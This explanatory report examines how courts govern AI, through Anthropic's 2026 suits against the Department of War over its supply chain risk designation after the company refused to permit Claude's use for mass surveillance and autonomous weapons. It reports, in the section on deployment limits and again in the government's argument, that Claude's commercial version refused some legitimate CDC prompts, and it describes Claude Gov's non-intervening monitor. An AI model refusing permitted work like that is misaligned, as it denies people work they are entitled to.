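# Lawsuits and court orders as a way of governing AI safety

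## How a lawsuit can limit what an AI system does

A society can decide what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do in several ways. A legislature can pass a statute. An agency can write a rule under powers that a statute gives it, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments. A president can sign an executive order, which directs federal agencies and applies to private companies only as far as existing law allows. Companies can make voluntary commitments, public promises that usually carry no legal penalty if broken. A lawsuit, by contrast, begins when someone claims that someone else has broken a law or a contract, and a judge must rule on that claim even if nobody has considered AI policy.

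Courts have become a *de facto* channel of AI governance, because cases that nobody designed as AI policy produce working rules for AI. A prominent example began in early 2026, when the US defense department (called the Department of War in court papers) fell out with Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the government moved to shut the company out of federal work. Judges had to decide the dispute under general laws on procurement, free speech and agency procedure.

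### Kinds of deployment limit

A deployment limit is any restriction on who may use an AI model or for what. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) rely on four main kinds. A usage policy is a set of contract terms that forbid certain uses. A customer who breaks them risks losing access or facing a claim for breach, but the policy does not technically prevent those uses. Developers also train models to refuse some requests. Monitoring uses separate software to watch incoming requests, which it can flag or block. Restricted access means that only some customers get the model, or a particular version of it.

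The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the limits on Claude in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version has alignment training, live safeguards that can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, is less restricted. Its monitor records a risk score for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Department did with the model. Separately, in 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

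Courts can act on some limits on AI systems more easily than others. A judge can enforce or strike down a contract clause in a short written order. Changing what a model refuses may take retraining, which a court can order but not do itself. The Anthropic dispute suited a courtroom partly because the disputed limits were written in a contract.

Governments can also restrict access to AI systems as customers, and they can press developers to drop their own limits. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to add a clause to all its contracts for AI services allowing "any lawful use" of the models. When Anthropic refused, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which bars the supplier from some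 or all procurement. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and within days the Treasury and other agencies had moved to drop it.

### Four routes from a courtroom to a deployed system

A lawsuit can limit an AI system most directly through a court order. An injunction orders a person or agency to do something or stop doing it, while a stay suspends a decision during review, temporarily removing the authority to act. The Supreme Court explained this difference in *Nken v. Holder*, a 2009 immigration case reproduced on FindLaw. A court can also vacate, or nullify, an agency's decision, but the extent of that power is disputed. The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) describes the solicitor general's 2022 argument to the Supreme Court that a judge may set a decision aside only for the parties to the case.

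A court order can protect an AI company from government punishment for limiting how its model is used, without requiring the government to keep using that model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) did this for Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin barred federal agencies from carrying out the president's directive, barred the Department of War from enforcing the designation at issue, and gave them until April 6 to report how they were complying. She left the Department free to stop using Claude and switch to another supplier by lawful means.

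An appeals court's published decision binds its later panels and the trial courts beneath it, so a ruling about one supplier also governs later cases about others. After the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against Anthropic in September 2026, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that more kinds of conduct could now count as a supply chain risk and that contractors faced more uncertainty. CCIA, a technology trade association, is not neutral, since it had joined an amicus brief (an argument from someone who is not a party) supporting Anthropic. Litigants also apply precedent by analogy, sometimes against the judges' wishes. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, an appeals court stressed that its copyright ruling against a defunct legal research startup was not about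 generative AI, but copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the reasoning in pending AI suits almost immediately.

Parties can settle a lawsuit at any time, so many cases never produce a ruling. A settlement binds only those who sign it and creates no precedent, and its terms may stay confidential. But the parties can agree to things that no judge could have ordered, such as a list of permitted uses or a schedule for changing a product. The Anthropic dispute nearly ended in a private agreement on the terms for military use of Claude. On March 4, five days before the company sued, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" on contract language.

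Finally, a lawsuit can have an effect without a ruling or a bargain, because people change course when they expect a suit or when it forces facts into the open. In March the government's lawyers said it had no present intent to enforce the broadest part of Hegseth's directive, which barred military contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. But they declined to be bound by that statement, so it gave Anthropic less protection than a court order would have. The suit also revealed that the government's entire written rationale for the designation was a four-page memorandum, finished after two of the three challenged actions. Anthropic, in turn, had to disclose the technical facts about Claude Gov's monitoring in sworn statements to make its case.

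### The stages of a federal case

A plaintiff starts a case by filing a complaint. In it, the plaintiff must show that the court has jurisdiction, allege a plausible violation of law and ask for a remedy (Congressional Research Service, *Lawsuits Against the Federal Government*, 2026). Most cases begin in a district court, usually before one judge drawn at random. Because federal policies take effect across the country, plaintiffs suing the government can often choose among several districts and tend to pick a favorable one, a practice called forum shopping.

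Some statutes send a challenger straight to an appeals court. Anthropic had to file in both a trial court and an appeals court because the Department had invoked two procurement statutes. One of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets an excluded supplier petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, reported that the company filed that petition on March 9, along with a separate complaint in California.

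The defendant then answers the complaint or asks the judge to dismiss it. A plaintiff who cannot wait may ask for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction. A restraining order lasts a short time, and a judge can issue it before the other side has notice. A preliminary injunction lasts while the case proceeds. Judge Lin declined to treat Anthropic's request as one for a restraining order because she wanted a fuller record and time for the government to respond. She granted the preliminary injunction 17 days after the complaint.

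In an ordinary suit, the parties next exchange documents and testimony, a process called discovery. In a challenge to an agency's decision, the judge often works instead from the administrative record, the file the agency compiled. Either side may then move for summary judgment, arguing that no genuine dispute remains over any fact that matters and that the law entitles it to win. If the facts are still in dispute, the case goes to trial. The median time from filing to trial was 33.7 months in the year to June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and more than a quarter of civil cases had been pending for over three years. Anthropic won summary judgment on most of its claims on August 27, less than six months after suing.

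The loser can appeal, within 60 days if the United States is a party. A party can appeal an order granting or refusing an injunction before the case ends. Three judges normally hear the appeal, and they accept the trial judge's findings of fact unless those are clearly wrong. The median time from notice of appeal to decision is a little over ten months. The government appealed Judge Lin's March injunction, but both sides then asked the appeals court to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled on the other designation.

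A party that loses before a panel of appeals court judges can ask for rehearing en banc, in which the full court reconsiders the decision. A majority of the active judges must agree, and under the *Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* (U.S. Courts, 2024) such rehearing is "not favored" except in a few situations, such as when a case raises a question of exceptional importance. The D.C. Circuit panel ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one on September 25. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records a petition for en banc rehearing on October 13 and lists the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 the circuit reversed rulings that had favored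 the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though a better guide than the low rate at which courts grant these petitions in general. After en banc review, the only remaining appeal is to the Supreme Court, which receives some 7,000 to 8,000 petitions a year and grants 50 to 80, so in many federal cases the appeals court's decision is final.

### How weighing harms can decide a case early

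A judge who grants a preliminary injunction is acting before anyone has fully proved anything. The Supreme Court therefore requires the plaintiff to show four things:

1. It is likely to succeed on the merits, that is, on the legal questions themselves.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later payment cannot make good.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides tips in its favor.
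4. An injunction is in the public interest.

The test for a stay is nearly the same, except that it requires a "strong showing" on the merits. When the government is the opposing party, the third and fourth factors merge, because the government's interest is treated as the public interest. In *Nken* the Supreme Court called the first two factors the most critical. A permanent injunction comes after judgment, so the plaintiff has already won on the law and must instead show that money would not be an adequate remedy.

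Two courts applied these tests to closely related designations of Anthropic and reached opposite results. In the opinion accompanying her March order, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) found that all four factors favored the company. Thirteen days later, the D.C. Circuit refused to stay the related designation without deciding who was likely to win. Its order, which The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted as *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, called the merits questions "novel and difficult." The three judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they gave more weight to the harm of "judicial management of how, and through whom," the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

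The courts weighed the harms differently. Judge Lin treated punishment for speech as an irreparable injury in itself. The D.C. Circuit judges saw no sign that anyone had silenced Anthropic, so they regarded its losses as mainly financial. They also believed that a stay would force the Department to keep dealing with a supplier it did not want, whereas Judge Lin had written her order so that it did not require this.

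Because of the refusal, the designation challenged in the D.C. Circuit stayed in force for more than five months before any judge there ruled on its legality. The Congressional Research Service notes that emergency orders can sometimes "effectively resolve a case," and customers who switch to a rival model in the meantime may not come back. An interim order can also shape the final one. When the government asked Judge Lin in August to delay her permanent injunction by seven days, she refused, partly because the government had been under the preliminary injunction since March and had identified no harm from it.

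### Who can sue, and how closely judges look

Federal courts decide only real disputes between parties with something at stake. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a ruling would probably remedy it. The Supreme Court stated this test in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw*. A developer that has lost contracts meets it easily, but a citizen who fears that an agency may one day misuse a model will probably fail because the injury is still hypothetical.

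The dispute must also continue throughout the case. If it ends, the case becomes moot and the judge must dismiss it without deciding it, unless an exception applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Mootness* surveys the exceptions. Under one of them, defendants cannot escape a ruling by pausing the conduct that led to the suit. They must make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not resume, and Judge Lin held that the government had not done so.

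Most challenges to agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the US statute under which courts set aside agency action that is unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious." An action is arbitrary and capricious if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The judge reviews the agency's reasoning, not whether a different policy would have been wiser. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)* (2024) cites a "strong presumption" that Congress wants this review to be available.

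Deference is the practice of accepting an official's judgment within limits. Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that in 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, 2024). Judges still owe agencies deference on policy choices and findings of fact (OCWR, *Loper Bright in Action*, 2025). Bolinder (2026) warns that a judge who is too strict replaces the experts' policy with the court's own, while one who defers too early lets the agency decide what the law means. Deference is strongest in national security, so it matters greatly to military uses of AI. Even there, the Supreme Court has held that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role."

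### Four standards for comparing the channels

Whether lawsuits are a good way to govern AI depends on the standards used to judge them. One standard is legitimacy, which requires that the people who decide have recognized authority and answer in some way to those their decisions affect. Federal judges do not answer to voters as legislators do, but they must give written reasons and keep to the law and the case in front of them. Another standard is speed, or how long it takes to get a binding answer to a dispute compared with how fast the technology changes. A sound ruling about a model that nobody uses any longer has limited value, except as precedent.

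Consistency means that similar cases get similar answers across courts and over time, so a developer can tell in advance what the law permits. Capture occurs when the interests a decision-making body ought to govern steer its decisions. In an agency, this can happen through lobbying or because officials expect to work for the industry later. Judges are harder to lobby, but a party with enough money can choose where to sue, pay for years of appeals, and settle the cases it expects to lose before they become precedent.

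## The case for courts: judges can stop the government punishing a developer's safety limits

Anthropic and its supporters hold that an AI developer may decide which uses its model is not yet safe for, explain why in public, and refuse to sell the model for them. In their view, the government may respond by buying from someone else, but it may not punish the developer. They look to courts to enforce this because existing law forbids such punishment, so Congress doesn't have to pass an AI statute first.

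Anthropic sued the Department of War and more than a dozen other agencies on March 9. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) made five claims: that the government had retaliated against the company's speech, that it had denied the company due process (notice and a fair chance to respond), that the president had exceeded his powers, and that the agencies had broken the APA in two ways.

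Free-speech groups from different political camps backed the company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, supported FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), as did the libertarian Cato Institute, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. In the parallel D.C. Circuit case, the Center for Democracy and Technology joined the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Jennifer Huddleston of Cato said in a statement, reported by Metz and Jenkins in *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*, that even if officials had real security concerns, the blacklisting went far beyond the least restrictive means of addressing them.

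People at rival labs supported Anthropic too. On the day Anthropic sued, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, asked to file a brief, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Judge Lin later quoted a brief by 38 employees of major AI companies, who warned that the government's actions would chill "professional debate" among the people who best understand the technology and its potential for misuse. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process." Those members hold government contracts, so they also had money at stake. The government had much less outside support. In the D.C. Circuit, the Clearinghouse lists a single brief on its side, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

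### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

Until early 2026 the Department of War treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. US defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude through the data company Palantir in November 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The Department began using Claude Gov in March 2025. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Department awarded the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into its work.

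Throughout this period, Anthropic banned the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. By January 2026 the Department's terms otherwise allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The Department did not treat the two bans as a security risk, and it identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

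The disagreement began in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Department's GenAI.mil platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that he thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

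The Department objected to letting a supplier set limits beyond those in the law. Michael told the press in early February that a company could not sell AI to the Department and then stop it from doing "Department of War things." He also said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 4 meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Michael took this as a demand for an approval role in military decisions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations apart from the usage policy itself.

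On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." But he said other vendors had never raised them, and no vendor would hold a veto over the Department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on February 27. He also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

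Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that current technology could not handle some uses safely and reliably. President Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed. On Truth Social he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY," ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Judge Lin called this ban a "secondary boycott" because it pressed other firms to cut off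 Anthropic even in work unrelated to defense.

Anthropic received two formal letters on March 4. One relied on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, the statute at issue in the D.C. Circuit, and the other on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the basis for the designation that Judge Lin reviewed.

### What Section 3252 allows

Congress passed the provision that became Section 3252 because it worried that a globalized technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The danger must come from an "adversary" who might sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it to spy on it or degrade it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements." As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American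 company to have received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

The secretary can skip the notice and hearing that contractors usually get before the government bars them, but Congress required other checks. The secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain to congressional committees which alternatives he considered. The Pentagon's own regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Section 3252 does not let the secretary bar a company from other agencies or order contractors to cut ties with it in unrelated business.

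In his risk assessment of Anthropic, a four-page memorandum dated March 2, Michael argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He said the risk had grown in steps. Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, then sought a role in approving operations and grew "increasingly hostile" through the press. Finally, during active military operations, one of its leaders questioned how the military was using its technology. Michael later explained that an Anthropic executive had put this question to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the use of its technology in that operation.

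Judge Lin ruled on these events in March and again in August. In March she decided only that Anthropic was likely to win. According to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026), she let the suit continue in April while the government appealed, and on July 30 she heard argument on a final judgment. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of that hearing, reports that she told the lawyers the government's evidence had, if anything, gotten worse since March. Her August opinion reached firm conclusions on the same grounds as the March one.

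### Punishment for speech

First Amendment retaliation is government punishment of a person or company for protected speech. To prove it, Anthropic had to show three things:

1. It engaged in activity that the First Amendment protects.
2. The government's response would discourage a person "of ordinary firmness" from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in that response.

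The burden of proof then shifts to the government, which must show that it would have acted the same way even if it had not wanted to retaliate, not just that it lawfully could have.

Judge Lin rejected the government's argument that the case involved only a company's position in a contract negotiation, not speech. The Supreme Court has held that contract negotiations can raise questions of great public concern, and in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) it recognized that the First Amendment can apply to pressure on a group's business relationships. Amodei had published an essay and given a newspaper interview about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The judge held that Anthropic's explanations of its limits and the reasons for them were protected speech, whether made in private or in public.

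The government did not contest the chilling effect. Judge Lin relied mostly on the officials' own writing to determine their motive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance," "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling." Michael's memorandum repeatedly cited the company's public statements as a reason to distrust it. The judge also noted that officials announced the punishment on social media before starting the formal process that was supposed to justify it. She thought this made little sense except as a way to make a public example of the company.

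The hardest factual question was whether the government would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. The government's lawyers said it would have, and Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 supports them, because he tied the designation to the contract deadline and did not demand silence. Judge Lin disagreed. She noted that Anthropic's two bans had been in place for two years while officials praised the company and gave it security clearances, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news. The government had also said in a filing that it feared hidden changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights, and Lin inferred that signing would not have spared Anthropic. This inference is weak, since officials could have had this fear and still dropped the matter once the company signed. The long record of good relations is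 much better evidence, because it is difficult to explain why the Department, within a few days, began treating terms it had accepted for years as a threat of sabotage.

The government also argued that its continued negotiations after Anthropic went public showed it was not retaliating. Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion. In her view, Michael was close to a deal in private while his superiors were publicly punishing the company for what it had said.

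### When the government is the customer

The government has more power over the speech of people who work for it than over the speech of the public. Under the framework from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), courts weigh an employee's speech against the government's interest in running its operations well. The Supreme Court extended this framework to independent contractors in 1996. If it applies to a company like Anthropic, the government can cite a loss of trust as a legitimate reason for ending the relationship.

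Judge Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply. The earlier cases involved ordinary contract decisions, such as ending an agreement or declining to award one. Here the government had barred Anthropic from all federal work and told private firms to shun it. It had also publicly labeled the company an adversary, which would deter other AI developers and defense contractors from speaking. She treated this as the government ruling over the public rather than managing its own suppliers. The government's lawyer, James Harlow, conceded at the hearing that *Pickering* does not cover actions outside a contractual relationship, though he maintained that most of what the government did fell inside one.

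She still applied the framework and reached the same result. The framework requires a legitimate government interest that outweighs the speech, and the government cited national security. According to Parloff, Harlow argued that the military can take a rifle apart to check that it meets specifications but cannot do the same with a frontier model. Harlow added that the Department needs each new version, and that every update gives the developer a chance to add an undisclosed guardrail. He cited the commercial version's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a sign of what might happen in wartime. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, answered that every frontier developer's models are opaque, so opacity cannot justify singling out Anthropic. He added that a real saboteur would promise anything to get the contract, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about its terms.

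Judge Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she found the measures far broader than the risk. A ban covering agencies with no security role could not protect military systems. She also thought the officials had not acted as if they really feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had talked of declaring Anthropic essential to national security. Weeks afterward, the White House was discussing joint work on Mythos, a powerful new model that Anthropic had begun deploying for defensive cybersecurity. At the hearing, Harlow asked for a week to answer whether agencies had expanded their use of Claude, saying that the answer involved confidential information and events outside the record.

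A recent Ninth Circuit precedent might have helped the government. In a 2026 case brought by a federal employees' union, the court held that some hostile remarks accompanying an executive order did not prove retaliation, because the order had a legitimate basis in national security and the government would have issued it anyway. Judge Lin distinguished that case because the hostile language here was in the challenged actions themselves. This comparison is likely to matter if the Ninth Circuit reviews her reasoning.

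### Notice before punishment

The Fifth Amendment's due process clause generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to object before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Harm to reputation alone does not count as a loss of liberty, so Anthropic relied on the "stigma-plus" doctrine, which requires an official stigma together with the loss of a legal right or benefit. The stigma was being labeled a potential saboteur, and the lost benefit was the right to compete for federal work like any other company.

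Judge Lin could draw on a D.C. Circuit decision from August 18, nine days before her ruling, which held that Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies," had suffered the same kind of injury. That line of cases requires the government to notify the company, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply, unless the government shows a particular need for urgency. Anthropic got none of this before the designation, and it learned the factual basis only after suing.

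How much process the Constitution requires depends partly on how likely notice is to prevent a mistake. Judge Lin thought it very likely here, because Michael's main fear rested on a misunderstanding of the technology. Once Anthropic hands over a Claude model for a national security system, the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The model does not change on its own, and a new version must replace the old one entirely, after the Department and outside cloud providers have tested it. Anthropic could have explained this in a letter. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and stopped relying on the idea that the company could interfere during an operation.

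The government replied that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterward, and that Section 3252 allows the secretary to limit disclosure. Judge Lin agreed that later review can be enough in a real emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. But the Department controlled when it would install new Claude models, so a risk from updates was not urgent. The government's claim to secrecy was also hard to accept after it filed the entire administrative record on the public docket. Its lawyers also cited Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that the label had caused no stigma. The judge gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction had blocked the measures.

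### The statute, the procedure and the reasons

The APA claims were narrower than the constitutional ones and did not depend on whether anyone had meant to punish speech. Judge Lin held that Anthropic's conduct did not meet the definition in Section 3252. Michael had written that the company's contract terms met it directly by giving the company an "operational veto." But Congress was concerned with covert acts by an adversary, and a supplier that states its terms openly during a negotiation is not acting covertly. In court the government argued instead that Anthropic's hostility made future sabotage more likely. The judge found nothing to connect a public disagreement, and one question from an executive who took no further action, with a plan to poison a model. She reasoned that if distrust alone were enough, the limits Congress placed on the secretary would have no effect.

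The Department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any. He sent congressional committees six identical letters without the discussion of alternatives that Section 3252 requires. The risk assessment came from Michael, Anthropic's counterpart in the contract talks, instead of the under secretary for intelligence. Michael explained that his office had taken over AI risk assessments after a reorganization, but the Department had not changed its regulation. The government called these errors harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Judge Lin answered that fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

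Finally, Judge Lin found the decision arbitrary and capricious, largely because the stated reasons looked like a pretext. Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday. Michael's memorandum was dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. The justification also shifted during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later his next declaration discussed only the risk from model updates. The government cited a 2022 Supreme Court decision, *Biden v. Texas*, to argue that a secretary may prefer an outcome before the formal process starts. Judge Lin noted that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering.

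The ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case, because the government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for it. Its remaining defense was that a court could not review a social media post because the post was not a final agency action. Judge Lin disagreed, because the secretary had announced a decision effective immediately, and the Department could enforce it quietly by not renewing the contracts of firms that ignored it.

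### What Anthropic lost, and what the court ordered

However, Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers by ordering all agencies to stop using Claude. The company had argued that no statute or constitutional provision authorized the order, but the Supreme Court has held that a president does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding his statutory authority. Anthropic had mentioned several procurement statutes only in passing. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a president could order a government-wide boycott of an AI supplier for reasons unrelated to its speech.

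Some agencies escaped some or all liability. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence against four of them, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board. It won another APA claim, that agencies had imposed sanctions without legal authority, against nine agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of War. It lost that claim against five others, including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, because they had taken only interim steps. Those five still lost on the First Amendment and due process claims.

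The March injunction was temporary. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California required Anthropic to post a bond of only $100, and she delayed the order for a week so that the government could seek emergency relief. In August she declared the government's actions unlawful and permanently barred the agencies from carrying them out. She also vacated the designation, the ban on contractors, and the steps that agencies had taken under the president's directive.

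The government objected to this relief, arguing that a court cannot issue a declaratory judgment against the president. Judge Lin replied that he was not a defendant and that her order was directed at the agencies. The government also argued that an injunction was unnecessary if she vacated the designation, but vacating it would not have stopped agencies from resuming the president's boycott.

The third objection concerned what the Department could do next. The government wanted the judge to send the designation back for correction while leaving it in force, as the D.C. Circuit had done in the Hesai case. Harlow predicted that the Department would fix any procedural defects and reach the same decision. Mongan thought it had no lawful way to do so. Judge Lin sided with Anthropic because the errors in Hesai were only procedural, while the errors here concerned the substance of Section 3252.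 This matters to the case for courts because, if the Department had merely skipped steps, it could complete them and punish Anthropic again. Under Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252, it would need actual grounds to suspect sabotage.

### A right to refuse, but no right to the sale

Judge Lin began her March opinion by saying that she would not decide whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, which she considered a public policy question. Both sides agreed that the Department could drop Claude and find a supplier willing to allow every lawful use. She repeated the point in August, and the Department went on phasing out Claude while her injunction was in force. Emil Michael nonetheless called the March order a "disgrace" and, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic*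 (2026), said it would disrupt Hegseth's ability to conduct operations "with the partners it chooses." Under the text of the order, however, the Department remained free to choose any supplier, though it could no longer use Section 3252 to keep Anthropic out of other contractors' work on national security systems.

The rulings therefore protect a developer that refuses, without endorsing its reasons. Judge Lin described Anthropic's concerns about reliability and surveillance as the company's beliefs, without testing them. A developer with badly mistaken safety limits would have the same protection. The First Amendment also does not preserve good limits if every rival accepts "all lawful uses" and takes the contract.

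The protection also has gaps. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no judge has decided whether the Act could force a developer to supply a model without restrictions. Judge Lin's August judgment did not cover the designation under Section 4713. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that, a week after the judgment, the government told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were separate actions and that her decision did not undermine the other one. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation in September.

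### The appeal in the Ninth Circuit

The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but did not ask that court for an emergency stay, so the injunction remained in force. On April 27, the Ninth Circuit put the appeal on hold and told the government to file a motion within 21 days after the D.C. Circuit case was resolved. Anthropic's request for rehearing in the D.C. Circuit was still pending in mid-November, so it is unclear whether the 21 days have started.

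The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's October summary lists the Ninth Circuit appeal as ongoing. It does not mention an appeal from the August judgment, which the government had until late October to file. A final judgment normally replaces a preliminary injunction, so the Ninth Circuit may have little left to decide in the pending appeal unless the government also challenges the August ruling. Until the Ninth Circuit rules, Judge Lin's decision binds the parties, but other judges do not have to follow her reading of Section 3252 or the First Amendment.

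## The case for the executive: the government decides what it buys and on what terms

The government and its supporters argue that if the Department of War may refuse to buy an AI model whose supplier limits its use, as Judge Lin accepted, it must also be able to keep that model out of the work its contractors do for it. They also argue that judges should be slow to second-guess how it does this. The D.C. Circuit largely agreed in September 2026, when it upheld the designation of Anthropic under Section 4713, a procurement statute under which only that court can review designations.

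### Why officials want the last word

Voters can remove the people who make military decisions, at least indirectly. The president appoints the secretary of war, the Senate confirms him, and Congress can question him and cut his budget. Voters don't choose a software company's executives. If a commander plans an operation around an AI model and the supplier objects partway through, a private firm has shaped a military decision without having to answer for the outcome.

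Thayer (2026), who had filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, made a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* the day after Judge Lin's August judgment. He objected that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on. But he agreed with her that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

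The worry about a veto applies even if Anthropic never demanded one, because somebody has to decide what a ban on "mass surveillance" covers in an unforeseen case, and the supplier may read the words differently from the Department. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), she spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines." Anthropic's list of restrictions had shrunk to two over the course of the negotiations, which is some evidence against that prospect.

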